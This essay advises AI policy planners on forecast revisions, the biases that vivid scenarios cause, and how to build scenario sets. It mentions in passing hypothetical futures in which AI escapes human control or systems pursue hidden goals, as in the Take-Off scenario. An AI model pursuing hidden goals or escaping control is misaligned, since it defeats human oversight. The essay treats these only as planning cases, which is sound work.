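In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on how AI companies use their own models. He finds that on real work, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too long. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

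This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can already do long research tasks alone. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which concerns a different company where people mostly use AI as an assistant. An assistant that often fails can still save time if researchers can spot its failures quickly. Naam's figures matter more for SAR, which has to work without human researchers. He acknowledges that seven doublings would close even a hundredfold gap, but at four months each they would take more than two years.

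### What the revisions mean for a plan

A government that timed a policy to the AI 2027 team's best guess could have been left exposed within a year. Suppose that in April 2025 a government had taken the story's date literally and passed emergency powers over AI companies that would expire at the end of 2027. By January 2026, both Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after the powers had lapsed. Suppose a second government had waited for the January forecasts and drafted a law to take effect in 2029. By November, the same team gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI would come before 2028, in which case the law would be too late.

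Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks a good plan must be ready in time if the crucial events come in 2027 and have a fallback if they come later. The second government could meet this standard by giving officials limited powers now and saving the larger law for 2029.

The spread of a forecast can be too narrow to give a planner the same protection. Suppose a planner was 80 percent sure that the team's model was sound and otherwise thought it was badly wrong. A speed-up of 1.7 had a 4 percent chance if the model was sound and, in the planner's view, a 30 percent chance if it was badly wrong. After observing that speed-up, the planner should be about 65 percent sure that the model is badly wrong. If the true speed-up was only 1.2, it was much less surprising.

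Two of the authors had adjusted the model's output in August because they did not fully trust it. Halstead lowered its 70 percent chance of AC by January 2030 to 60 percent, and Lifland also moved his forecast later. Both were allowing for unknown problems that would delay AI, but the surprise pointed to earlier dates. Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident because three ways of forecasting AC gave similar dates, but he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement was weaker support than it looked.

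These revisions don't prove that the team forecasts badly. A good forecaster should change a guess when the evidence changes, and should not be able to predict beforehand which way it will move. We can't yet tell which forecast was best, because AC, SAR and TED-AI have not arrived. The November forecast is the newest, but its dates could move later again if the METR estimate turns out to be too high.

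One team's record is also a small sample. The authors share a model and much of their evidence, so three forecasts from them provide less evidence than three from people who work separately. A larger group helps only if its members' disagreements show up in the predictions being scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But two people can predict the same scores and still disagree about when such AI will arrive, because one thinks benchmarks reveal less about real work. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize, and scoring their benchmark predictions would not settle it.

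## Checking whether one scenario has biased judgement, and whether more scenarios help

A planner who keeps up with the newest forecasts can still misjudge how likely a scenario is just because they have read it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI systems will outdo humans at everything by 2030, then reads *AI 2027* and raises the estimate to 40 percent. The official may have met arguments that justify the increase, or may just have been swayed by a vivid story.

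People who warn about "anchoring" on a scenario tend to use the word for several different psychological effects. Strictly, anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. The conjunction fallacy means judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. The simulation heuristic means judging how likely an outcome is by how easily one can imagine a story that leads to it. A reader can ignore the year in a scenario and still overestimate how likely the story is because it is easy to picture, so a check for one effect may miss another.

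### Starting from a number

In the classic 1974 demonstration of anchoring, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent, and people who saw it stop at 65 gave 45 percent. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the gap. Later researchers found anchoring when people priced gambles, estimated probabilities and answered factual questions.

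A number spun on a wheel has no bearing on the United Nations, so any influence it has on people's estimates is a mistake. But the year in a forecast scenario carries information, because it comes from research, and it may be reasonable for a reader to move some way towards it. Nobody can tell from the size of the move alone how much of it is bias.

Anchoring probably does more harm to the range around a forecast than to the forecast itself. People who set a range by working outwards from their best guess tend to stop too soon. In most of the early studies, ranges that should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time missed it about 30 percent of the time. A planner who starts from 2027 and allows a few years on either side may well make the same error.

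People can also anchor on the probability of a single step. In one experiment, most people turned down an even-odds bet in favour of a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag that was 90 percent red. That bet has only a 48 percent chance of winning. People also preferred the even-odds bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance. In both cases they seem to have started from the chance of one draw and adjusted too little. The same habit would make a scenario with seven plausible steps look too likely, an error that multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps corrects. It would also make a disaster that could happen by any of seven unlikely routes look too unlikely, which combining the probabilities of the routes corrects.

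### Judging a story likelier than its parts

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The second chance cannot be higher, because the suspension happens in every future where both events happen. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. Similarly, the average estimate for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption was 0.22 percent by itself and 0.36 percent with a dramatic rise in oil prices added.

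Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. It isn't obvious which group was further from the truth. The people who read only about a suspension may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland. A scenario can help a planner by reminding them of a route to an outcome. Suppose a planner gives a 5 percent chance to humans losing control of AI by any route, then reads *AI 2027* and gives 10 percent to losing control through a race with China. The two estimates are inconsistent, but the 5 percent may be the one that needs to change.

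Other experiments found the contradiction in individual people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, to 142 students. Asked which was more probable, 85 percent chose "bank teller and active feminist" over "bank teller". Expertise did little to prevent the error. In 91 percent of direct comparisons, practising doctors ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. Training in statistics helped on one version of the Linda question, though 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still got it wrong.

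The effect was stronger when the added detail looked like a cause of the outcome. In one test, 58 percent of students thought a man picked from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man in the survey, only 29 percent made the equivalent mistake. Scenario writers try to connect events by cause, which helps them find hidden assumptions but also makes the story feel likelier than it is. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn that using them as the main way to judge probabilities "can be highly misleading".

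The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig object that some of these answers may be sensible replies to a badly posed question. In everyday speech "probable" can mean "plausible", and a reader may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Gigerenzer also argued that many such biases disappear when the question is about frequencies, as Collins recounts in the blog post *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Collins has some sympathy with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to overturn the original findings.

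The objection about language is only partly right. Of 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among several, as the experimenters intended. When students had to choose which statement about Linda to bet on, so that the word "probable" no longer mattered, 56 percent still chose the worse bet.

Gigerenzer's argument about frequencies is stronger, and results in the 1983 paper support it. Students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65 percent made the error of giving a higher figure for the second group. The error rate fell to 25 percent when the survey had 100 men and students estimated how many were in each group. With percentages, it fell to 31 percent when students estimated how many men were over 55 before estimating how many were over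 55 and had had a heart attack.

Scenario readers can make both changes. They can imagine 100 futures that begin the same way and ask first in how many a foreign intelligence service steals the model, then in how many of those the two governments negotiate. They can't count real futures the way a doctor can count patients, so the wording will make their answers more consistent but may not make them accurate.

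### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. Asking some participants in each experiment to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference. Carroll concluded that imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind, and that people take this ease as a sign that the event is likely.

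However, the football students' predictions of the team's season record did not differ, even though they concerned the same team and season. So picturing an outcome can change one forecast without changing a closely related one. A planner should check the judgement that matters for the policy and not assume that a vivid story has distorted every judgement.

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews later work in which people explained why a hypothetical event might happen and then judged it more likely. The effect appeared with elections, sports, theories about society and people's expectations of their own performance. In one case the added confidence was still there a week later. Imagining an event repeatedly can also strengthen the effect. This may be a greater problem for scenario authors than for readers, since an author goes over the same future for months, but this is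 a guess from experiments in which people spent minutes on the task.

### Writing a rival explanation

Hirt and Markman tested whether explaining a different outcome would undo the bias caused by explaining only one. In their most useful experiment, run in May and June 1993, 115 volunteers who said they knew baseball read detailed reports on the seven teams in one division of the National League. Some then wrote down why the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of those also explained why another team might. Everyone then estimated the Expos' chances.

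| What participants explained | Average estimate that the Expos would finish first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The Expos finishing first | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then another team of the participant's choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Writing one explanation added 23 points. Writing a second removed nearly all of that increase, as long as the other team had a believable chance of winning. Explaining a Marlins victory hardly helped, because the Marlins were in their first season and people expected them to do badly.

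The alternative scenario did not have to be the opposite of the original. In an experiment with 548 students and an imaginary football match, explaining a narrow win and then a convincing win for the same team returned judgements to the level of people who had explained nothing. These students still remembered more facts that favoured that team. Hirt and Markman think the second explanation makes people realise that the result is less predictable than it seemed, so they start considering further possibilities on their own. Consistent with this, in a third experiment, about whether risk-taking makes a good firefighter, people who had explained two relationships often mentioned one they had not been asked about.

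This is encouraging for a scenario with two endings, such as *AI 2027*, because the endings need not be opposites to make a reader less confident in one of them. But both endings start from much the same premises, so a reader who compares them may become less sure how the October vote would go without ever questioning those premises. A rival scenario would have to start from different premises to prompt that questioning.

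An alternative scenario also has to be believable to the reader. An AI researcher who thinks a ten-year plateau is absurd will treat a plateau scenario the way the baseball fans treated the Marlins. An implausible alternative can even make the main scenario seem more likely by contrast. In other experiments, adding implausible alternatives often made people judge the main outcome more likely when they expressed its chance in words or bets, but not when they gave numbers.

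One or two rival scenarios that the planner takes seriously are better than a long list. People who had to recall 12 occasions on which they had been assertive judged themselves less assertive than people who had to recall six, apparently because finding 12 was hard. Similarly, a planner who struggles to invent a tenth rival scenario could conclude that the original was right.

The remedy restored people to where they would have been without the experiment, which is not necessarily where they should have been. The volunteers who explained nothing gave the Expos 46 percent, yet on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. If they thought the Phillies had at least the same chance, that left 8 percent for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly plausible. (The Phillies won the division.)

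Knowledge offered some protection. Among people who explained only an Expos victory, those who scored better on a baseball quiz gave lower estimates. AI specialists may therefore resist a vivid story better than the public, though their knowledge may help them less than it helped baseball fans, who have seen how past seasons turned out. Nobody has seen a transition to superintelligence.

### What several scenarios do to experts

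Most of this evidence comes from students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied people much more like AI policy planners. They were transport executives, government officials and others whom American transport agencies had invited for their knowledge. The agencies were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years, and told the experts that their answers would inform the plan.

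A few days before a one-day workshop, each expert judged whether the agency should make each investment and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, the experts discussed only their own scenario, rated how useful each investment would be in it, and answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, they heard from all the groups, discussed which investments were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, and answered a third time.

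Experts at a state transport department had changed 55 percent of their judgements by the end of the day, and those at an ocean port had changed almost 70 percent. Average confidence barely changed. At the port, it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after. At the transport department, the share of recommendations in favour of investing fell from 80 to 73 percent, but experts still called 46 percent of recommendations highly certain.

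The number of changed answers is only weak evidence that the workshops had an effect. There was no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's view, and people who answer the same question twice in a week often answer differently even without a workshop in between. The port also used a seven-point confidence scale and the transport department a four-point one. A finer scale picks up more small changes, which could explain part of the difference between the two sites.

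More tellingly, after the morning session experts became more favourable to investments that did well in the scenario they had used, and less favourable to those that did badly. Yet they had been asked about the next 30 years, whatever happened, and assigning a scenario by chance doesn't make it more probable. Some experts may have had a good reason to change their minds, such as learning about needs they had overlooked. Even so, a ministry that gives all its advisers the same scenario should expect their advice to favour investments that suit it. The measure isn't fully independent, because the experts' own votes determined how well an investment did. But the scenarios were assigned at random, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain the pattern.

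Using all the scenarios also led the experts to prefer more flexible ways of making particular investments. An equivalent in AI policy might be a law that lets a regulator tighten reporting rules in stages, instead of fixing them for a decade.

Earlier experiments on confidence conflict with this one and with each other. As Phadnis and colleagues recount, Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges around their forecasts. Kuhn and Sniezek found in 1996 that psychology undergraduates who had used one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group when forecasting subjects such as Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Schoemaker had no control group, so his design was worse for isolating the effect of scenarios, but his students were more like professional planners and chose issues they knew. AI policy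 partly resembles both experiments, because the specialists know the field well but have to judge changes far outside their experience.

Using more scenarios can also distort people's probability estimates. Philip Tetlock, who followed political experts' predictions for about two decades, reported in 2005 that scenario exercises could lead experts to give mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than one. Each scenario makes its own outcome easier to picture, and a reader who raises the probability of one outcome may forget to lower the others. So it would be a mistake to give an official five vivid AI scenarios, ask how likely each is, and treat the answers as a forecast.

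### Whether the decisions get better

A planner could accept some distorted probabilities if scenarios led to better choices. The famous case for scenarios, Shell in the 1973 oil shock, is an anecdote. Nobody knows how Shell would have done without them, and people tell the story because it ended well. By 1981, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenario planning, according to a survey that Phadnis and colleagues cite, and hardly anyone talks about those it did not help. In one field study, companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but strong companies may have more time and money for planning.

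*Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* reports experiments in which people predicted demand for a product and decided how much of it to make. Giving them an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario made their production decisions worse and did not reduce their overconfidence. They seemed to discount whichever scenario did not fit the latest sales figures, which made them more inclined to see a trend in random ups and downs.

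Officials working on AI policy have plenty of chances to do the same. In January 2026, after a year in which the *AI 2027* team had moved its dates later, a slow scenario would have felt realistic and a fast one dated. By November the reverse was true. The experiment's ups and downs were random, while METR's findings about Anthropic may reflect a real acceleration, so the analogy is imperfect. But officials who have both scenarios and read only the one that matches the month's news are in effect planning for only one scenario.

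Demand forecasting also has a different purpose from policymaking. A manufacturer needs a good estimate of next month's sales, and two extreme scenarios add little to that, whereas a policy has to work in futures its sponsors don't expect. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) designed a comparison closer to the policy problem in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants used either scenarios or forecasts to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives under great uncertainty. According to Columbia Climate School's project page of the same name, the researchers planned to measure how often people identified the successful adaptive strategy.

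That is a better measure than confidence, since a person can become more confident in a bad plan. It works for a made-up fishery because the experimenters know which strategy succeeds, but nobody can score an AI treaty that way in advance. An experiment like this can therefore show how people use a set of futures they are given, but not whether the set contains the futures that matter.

### Checks a planner can use

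The simplest precaution is to write down estimates before reading the scenario, both of how likely its broad events are and of how well the policy would do. Afterwards, the planner writes a reason beside every number that has changed. "I hadn't realised that a company might keep its best system for its own research" counts as a reason. If the planner can only write that the future now seems more real, the old number should probably stand. The earlier estimate can itself act as an anchor, so it is better treated as a record for comparison than as a figure to defend. Anyone who wrote the scenario already knows what is in it, and will need to ask colleagues who haven't read the draft for their estimates.

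An office with a dozen staff can test itself using a method adapted from the freight workshops. It randomly assigns half the staff to read a scenario with very fast AI progress and the other half to read one in which progress stalls. Everyone then privately rates the same policy, taking all possible futures into account. If the two groups' ratings differ sharply, the scenarios have influenced them, though not necessarily for bad reasons. With only six people in each group, a small difference could easily be due to chance.

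The next step is to write a rival scenario that changes an initial condition and that the writer believes could happen. A page is enough if it explains how the world got there. *AI 2027* readers might explain how a rival caught up by downloading an openly published model, or why the AI systems turned out to be easy to control. A list of arguments can serve the same purpose. *Reasons for Confidence* describes an experiment in which people had to list every reason they could find for and against both possible answers to a question, and rate the strength of each, before saying how sure they were. Hirt and Markman count it among the studies in which considering the opposite reduced overconfidence.

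Finally, the planner should divide the possibilities into futures that cannot overlap and that leave nothing out, and make their probabilities add up to 100 percent. "China is close behind" and "alignment is hard" won't do as two entries, because both can be true. Here is an invented example for a planner who estimated four futures before and after reading a scenario about each:

| Situation at the end of 2030 | Before reading | After reading | Scaled to 100% |
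|---|---|---|---|
| AI has outdone humans at everything and escaped their control | 25% | 45% | 32% |
| AI has outdone humans at everything and remains under control | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| AI has not got that far, because governments halted it | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| AI has not got that far, for any other reason | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

The planner felt that loss of control had become 20 points more likely. Dividing every estimate by 1.4, so that they total 100%, reduces that rise to 7 points and increases the last future's fall from 5 points to 15. This is only a starting point, since it assumes that each story inflated the estimate for its own future by the same proportion. It would be better to go back through the reasons and decide which estimates to lower to remove the extra 40 points.

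Checking that the probabilities sum to 100 percent detects only inconsistency. A planner who gives 85 percent to the first scenario and 5 percent to each of the other three passes, whether or not reading the scenario raised the 85 percent estimate. Finding out whether it did requires comparing that estimate with one the planner made before reading.

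## Building a set of scenarios from initial conditions and branch points

A planner with time to write only four or five scenarios has to leave out nearly every possible future. The choice of scenarios is easiest to defend if it starts from the policy decision, because many differences between futures don't affect what a government should do.

### From a decision to a tree

Suppose a government has to decide by June 2027 whether to pass a security law, a licensing law, both or neither. The security law would require AI companies to protect their models from foreign intelligence services. The licensing law would require them to get permission before training their most powerful systems. Each law would take 18 months to come into force, so the scenarios have to run past the end of 2028. The planner can ignore futures that only diverge in the 2040s.

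The planner then lists the uncertainties that could change which law is worth having, and separates the initial conditions from the branch points. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether research today could settle the question. It could reveal how hard alignment is, since that is already a fact, but not whether a foreign service will try to steal a model in 2028, because the people who run the service haven't decided. If the choice of law depends on an initial condition, it may be worth paying for research before choosing. If it depends on a branch point, the planner needs to know who will decide and whether anyone can influence them.

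Readers can easily mistake an initial condition for a branch point in a story. In Plateau, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a company bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model so far. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better and investors flee. In the other, it works, a rival publishes an equally good model, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. The run reveals an initial condition, because whether that much computing power would be enough was a fact before the run began, and nobody in the story chooses the result.

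The government's own choices don't belong in the tree, because they are what the planner wants to test. For this reason the Government Office for Science leaves any intervention by the British government out of its 2030 scenarios. In the example, the branch should therefore be whether a foreign service tries to steal a model rather than whether it succeeds, because success depends partly on the security law.

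Each uncertainty then needs two or three values, defined precisely enough that two readers would classify the same future the same way. For example, the Centre for Future Generations defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, where "one company is ahead" would be too vague. Finally, the planner removes combinations that cannot occur and, from the rest, chooses scenarios that call for different policies.

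### Forty-eight paths

In an example tree, alignment is hard (probability 0.5), moderately hard (0.3) or easy (0.2). Four events may follow: the leading company keeps its best system for its own research instead of selling access, a foreign intelligence service tries to steal it, an employee warns the press, and the two governments start to negotiate. Each event has a 0.7 chance of happening, whatever came before. With three starting conditions and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of events, the tree has 48 paths.

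The most likely path starts with hard alignment and includes all four events. Its probability is 12 percent, as in the earlier example. The path with the same events after a moderately hard start has a probability of 7 percent, and no other path has more than about 5 percent. The two most likely paths together cover 19 percent of the probability, the top five cover 35 percent, and the top ten cover 54 percent. It takes nine paths to reach half and 23 to reach 80 percent.

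These figures depend on how predictable the branches are. If each event had a 0.9 chance, the two most likely paths would have a combined probability of 52 percent. But few people can honestly claim to be 90 percent sure what a company, a spy agency, a worried employee and two governments will each do. Adding a fifth branch with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would double the number of paths and reduce the combined probability of the top two to 13 percent.

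A handful of stories therefore can't cover the tree by probability. They can still be useful if each one represents a group of paths that call for the same policy. Suppose the licensing law is worth its cost only if alignment is hard, and the security law only if a foreign service tries to steal a model. The other three branches and the difference between moderate and easy alignment then stop mattering, and the 48 paths fall into four groups:

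| Group of futures | Paths | Probability | Laws worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard, and a foreign service attempts theft | 8 | 35% | Both |
| Alignment is hard, and nobody attempts theft | 8 | 15% | Licensing only |
| Alignment is moderate or easy, and a foreign service attempts theft | 16 | 35% | Security only |
| Alignment is moderate or easy, and nobody attempts theft | 16 | 15% | Neither |

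Four stories, one from each group, now represent the whole tree. Choosing the most likely paths would have worked much worse. Even a planner who wrote up the seven most likely paths would have missed the last group, in which both laws are a waste of money.

The planner can check that each law works about equally well throughout a group by taking the path in the group that differs most from the story in every other respect and seeing whether the same laws are still worth having. For example, if licensing would fail once the company sold access to its system in dozens of countries, the planner should split the group by whether the company sells access.

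The tree also shows how much a scenario with two endings but only one start leaves out. Suppose both endings start with hard alignment and differ only in whether the governments negotiate at the end. Together they cover 17 percent of the probability. Writing all 16 endings from that start would raise the figure to 50 percent, the most that start can cover. The licensing law would look worthwhile in all 16, because the planner would have tested it only in futures where alignment is hard.

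*AI 2027* has this limitation, and its endings share another premise besides alignment. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power in the story while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they are. A government considering a programme to improve those defences would need a scenario in which they had improved.

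A third shared premise is that the leading company stays well ahead of its American rivals. In a LessWrong reply to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone writing as a member of the scenario's team said they now thought the race was closer, but still considered the original assumption a reasonable guess. The essay describes the race ending as the only realistic path and the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, only one of the two endings provides a realistic test. Adding more endings from the same start would help with that, but testing the shared premises would require a new start.

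### Grids and morphological analysis

The usual shortcut is to choose two uncertainties, take the two extremes of each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) does this with the pace of AI progress and the development of workers' skills. In its "Supercharged Progress" scenario, AI improves exponentially and people are widely prepared to use it.

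Readers can keep the four futures of a two-by-two grid in mind and see at once how they differ, but the grid leaves out everything that isn't on its two axes. In the tree above, someone might choose as axes whether the company sells access and whether the governments negotiate. The four resulting stories would be distinct, but they wouldn't help anyone decide which law to pass. The four groups in the table also form a two-by-two grid, which is useful because its axes are the two features that the choice of law depends on. A grid is a good way to present an analysis of which features matter to a decision, but it is risky to use one instead of doing that analysis.

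Adding factors, or more values for each factor, soon makes the work unmanageable. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a grid that combines three arrival dates for AGI with three levels of alignment difficulty, and puts the limit for reasoning through the combinations by hand at around four to six factors. It describes a paper in which Hua and Belfield examine how well European competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their five factors have 486 combinations, so they mostly assessed the law against one factor at a time.

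Judging each factor separately saves a lot of work but misses interactions between factors. A planner might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and prefer easy alignment to hard. But if alignment is easy, AGI in five years might be better than AGI in 20.

Morphological analysis considers combinations of factors but still produces a short list of scenarios. The planner lists the factors and their possible values, then compares the values in pairs and rules out any pair that could not occur together, along with every combination containing it. Nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations but only 36 pairs of factors, each with four pairs of values to check, for a total of 144 checks. Ruling out a single pair of values removes 128 of the 512 combinations.

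Larger problems need a computer. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis also reviews, defined 14 factors with 15,116,544 possible combinations. They surveyed experts on each factor and used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the answers. As Convergence Analysis points out, the scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' predictions. A future that hardly any experts expect is also unlikely to form a cluster, though a planner worried about surprises may want to include it.

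A subtler weakness of the method is that people can rule out a pair because they guess that the two events are unlikely to happen together, and then treat that guess as if they had shown a logical contradiction. Each wrong guess removes a large block of futures and leaves no sign that they are missing.

### How three organisations built their sets

The Centre for Future Generations came closest to following the full procedure, between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. They cut these to nine by removing factors that mainly act through others, as a public backlash does, and factors that mainly result from others, as job losses do. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, formed all the combinations, and discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

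Applying the four exclusions described in the centre's method would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Staff then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, mostly by judging which futures resembled each other. Twenty outside experts, none with direct industry ties, commented on the drafts. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after the feedback they wrote two endings, one with a war and one with a long stand-off.

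Two of the exclusions show how a set can lose important futures. One applies to futures without an international agreement. It removes any in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The staff thought these conditions could not both be true, but read literally, they are both true if the front-runner is Chinese, since the leading American developer is then behind. A government therefore can't use the set to test how its policy would do if a Chinese developer led by a year and there was no agreement.

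The other exclusion removes futures where powerful models are openly available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The staff dropped this possibility to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, "not because it is unlikely". The exclusion is reasonable for an official preparing for cyberattacks, but it is a serious problem for one deciding whether to restrict open models, because the set includes the futures in which a restriction would help and leaves out those in which it would only do harm.

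The set also has no separate factor for how well companies protect their models. The staff classed weak security as a cause that matters mainly because it lets models leak or helps China catch up. A planner considering the security law would have to add it back as a factor.

The Government Office for Science published its current set in June 2026, based on a 2023 design to which more than 70 experts contributed. The 2023 version had five uncertainties with two extremes each, making 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the update, staff separated job losses from AI adoption to make a sixth uncertainty, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. The five scenarios are a tiny selection from the 15,625 combinations these scores allow. Staff based them largely on the earlier themes and added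 a new one, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

Two of the five scenarios describe a slowdown in AI progress, two describe continued progress, and one, Take-Off, describes systems that outperform experts at virtually everything. In Take-Off, the systems have hidden goals, China is close behind, and safety is a low priority. The set includes no scenario in which such systems stay under control. If a policy fails in Take-Off, a department can't tell whether the cause was the power of the systems, their hidden goals or the race with China. To find out, it would need a second take-off scenario that changed one of these and kept the others.

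The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) planned a narrower set of scenarios, based on four levels of AI capability, from a plateau to transformative advances, according to its summary of a March 2025 expert meeting (OECD, 2025). Several experts objected that this was "a largely linear progression" and left out politics, economics and how well AI systems share human values. Others replied that a scenario exercise has to limit its variables to be rigorous. As a compromise, the group considered starting with technical capabilities and adding the wider context in later work.

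*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each one, the paper projects the longest software task that AI could complete more than half the time by mid-2030, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If progress stalls, this length doubles once and stops at four hours. If progress slows, with each doubling taking 30 percent longer, it reaches two days. If progress continues at the current rate, it reaches 24 days, and if progress accelerates, with each doubling 10 percent faster than the last, it exceeds a month.

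Each scenario also has two variants with a different mix of abilities. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason well but struggle to retain anything they learn after training. The variants partly address the objection about a linear progression, but not the part about politics. The set is useful for working out what technical challenges a policy would have to handle. It isn't much help in choosing between the security and licensing laws, because alignment and theft don't vary across the scenarios.

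### Whether to give probabilities

None of the three sets comes with probabilities. The OECD's March 2025 plan included assessing how likely each scenario was, but by the final paper Hobbs and colleagues thought this too difficult. The experts they consulted disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions leading to it. This reasoning makes sense, since an official who sees 45 percent beside one story and 10 percent beside another may read only the first and go back to planning for a single future.

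Some of these probabilities also depend on what readers do. The chance of an international AI treaty depends partly on the governments the scenarios were written for, and a low estimate could discourage them from pursuing one. Forecasters can deal with this by stating a condition, such as "if Britain does nothing new", though readers tend to forget conditions.

Convergence Analysis observes that a strategy will usually succeed in some scenarios and fail in others. The argument for assigning probabilities is that a planner therefore has to judge which scenarios are more likely. If the scenarios come without probabilities, readers have to supply their own, as the climate scientist Stephen Schneider complained about the emissions scenarios, and many will probably weight every scenario equally. For the British set, equal weights would mean a 40 percent chance of a slowdown, 40 percent for continued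 progress and 20 percent for a take-off. Nobody at the Government Office for Science proposed those figures, which only reflect how many scenarios the staff wrote about each outcome.

Authors who refuse to give probabilities for their scenarios may still have useful information about how likely each one is. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios, although some experts also found the extremes plausible. Someone who read only the four scenarios would not learn what the experts expected.

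The Centre for Future Generations estimates how much computing power the largest training run would use in each of its scenarios, and elsewhere it recommends combining scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections". Such estimates make the scenarios easier to compare, but they don't determine how much a minister should spend on preparing for each.

Two of the sets would have to be redesigned before anyone could assign probabilities to their scenarios. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and the real future will contain elements of each. Hobbs and colleagues say theirs don't cover everything plausible. The groups in a tree don't overlap and together cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

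The best compromise is to put rough probabilities for groups of futures in a separate document that officials read after they have worked through every scenario. The numbers needn't be precise. If the security law does one unit of harm in every future and prevents four units wherever a foreign service attempts theft, it is worth passing when the chance of an attempt is above 25 percent. An official who says 40 percent and one who says 70 percent should both vote for it. They need to argue about the probability only if one of them puts it below 25 percent.

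### Faults to look for in a finished set

Readers who want to avoid the extremes are drawn to a comfortable middle scenario. In the British set, the third of the five is Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms, labour markets adapt and allies agree on safety standards. The staff had good reason to include a hopeful future, but a busy department could easily treat it as the official forecast. An even number of scenarios removes the single middle one, although readers can still settle on the middle two. It helps more to include a difficult problem in the pleasant scenario. In Augmented Growth, governments struggle to confirm that other countries are following the shared standards, so a treaty still needs inspectors.

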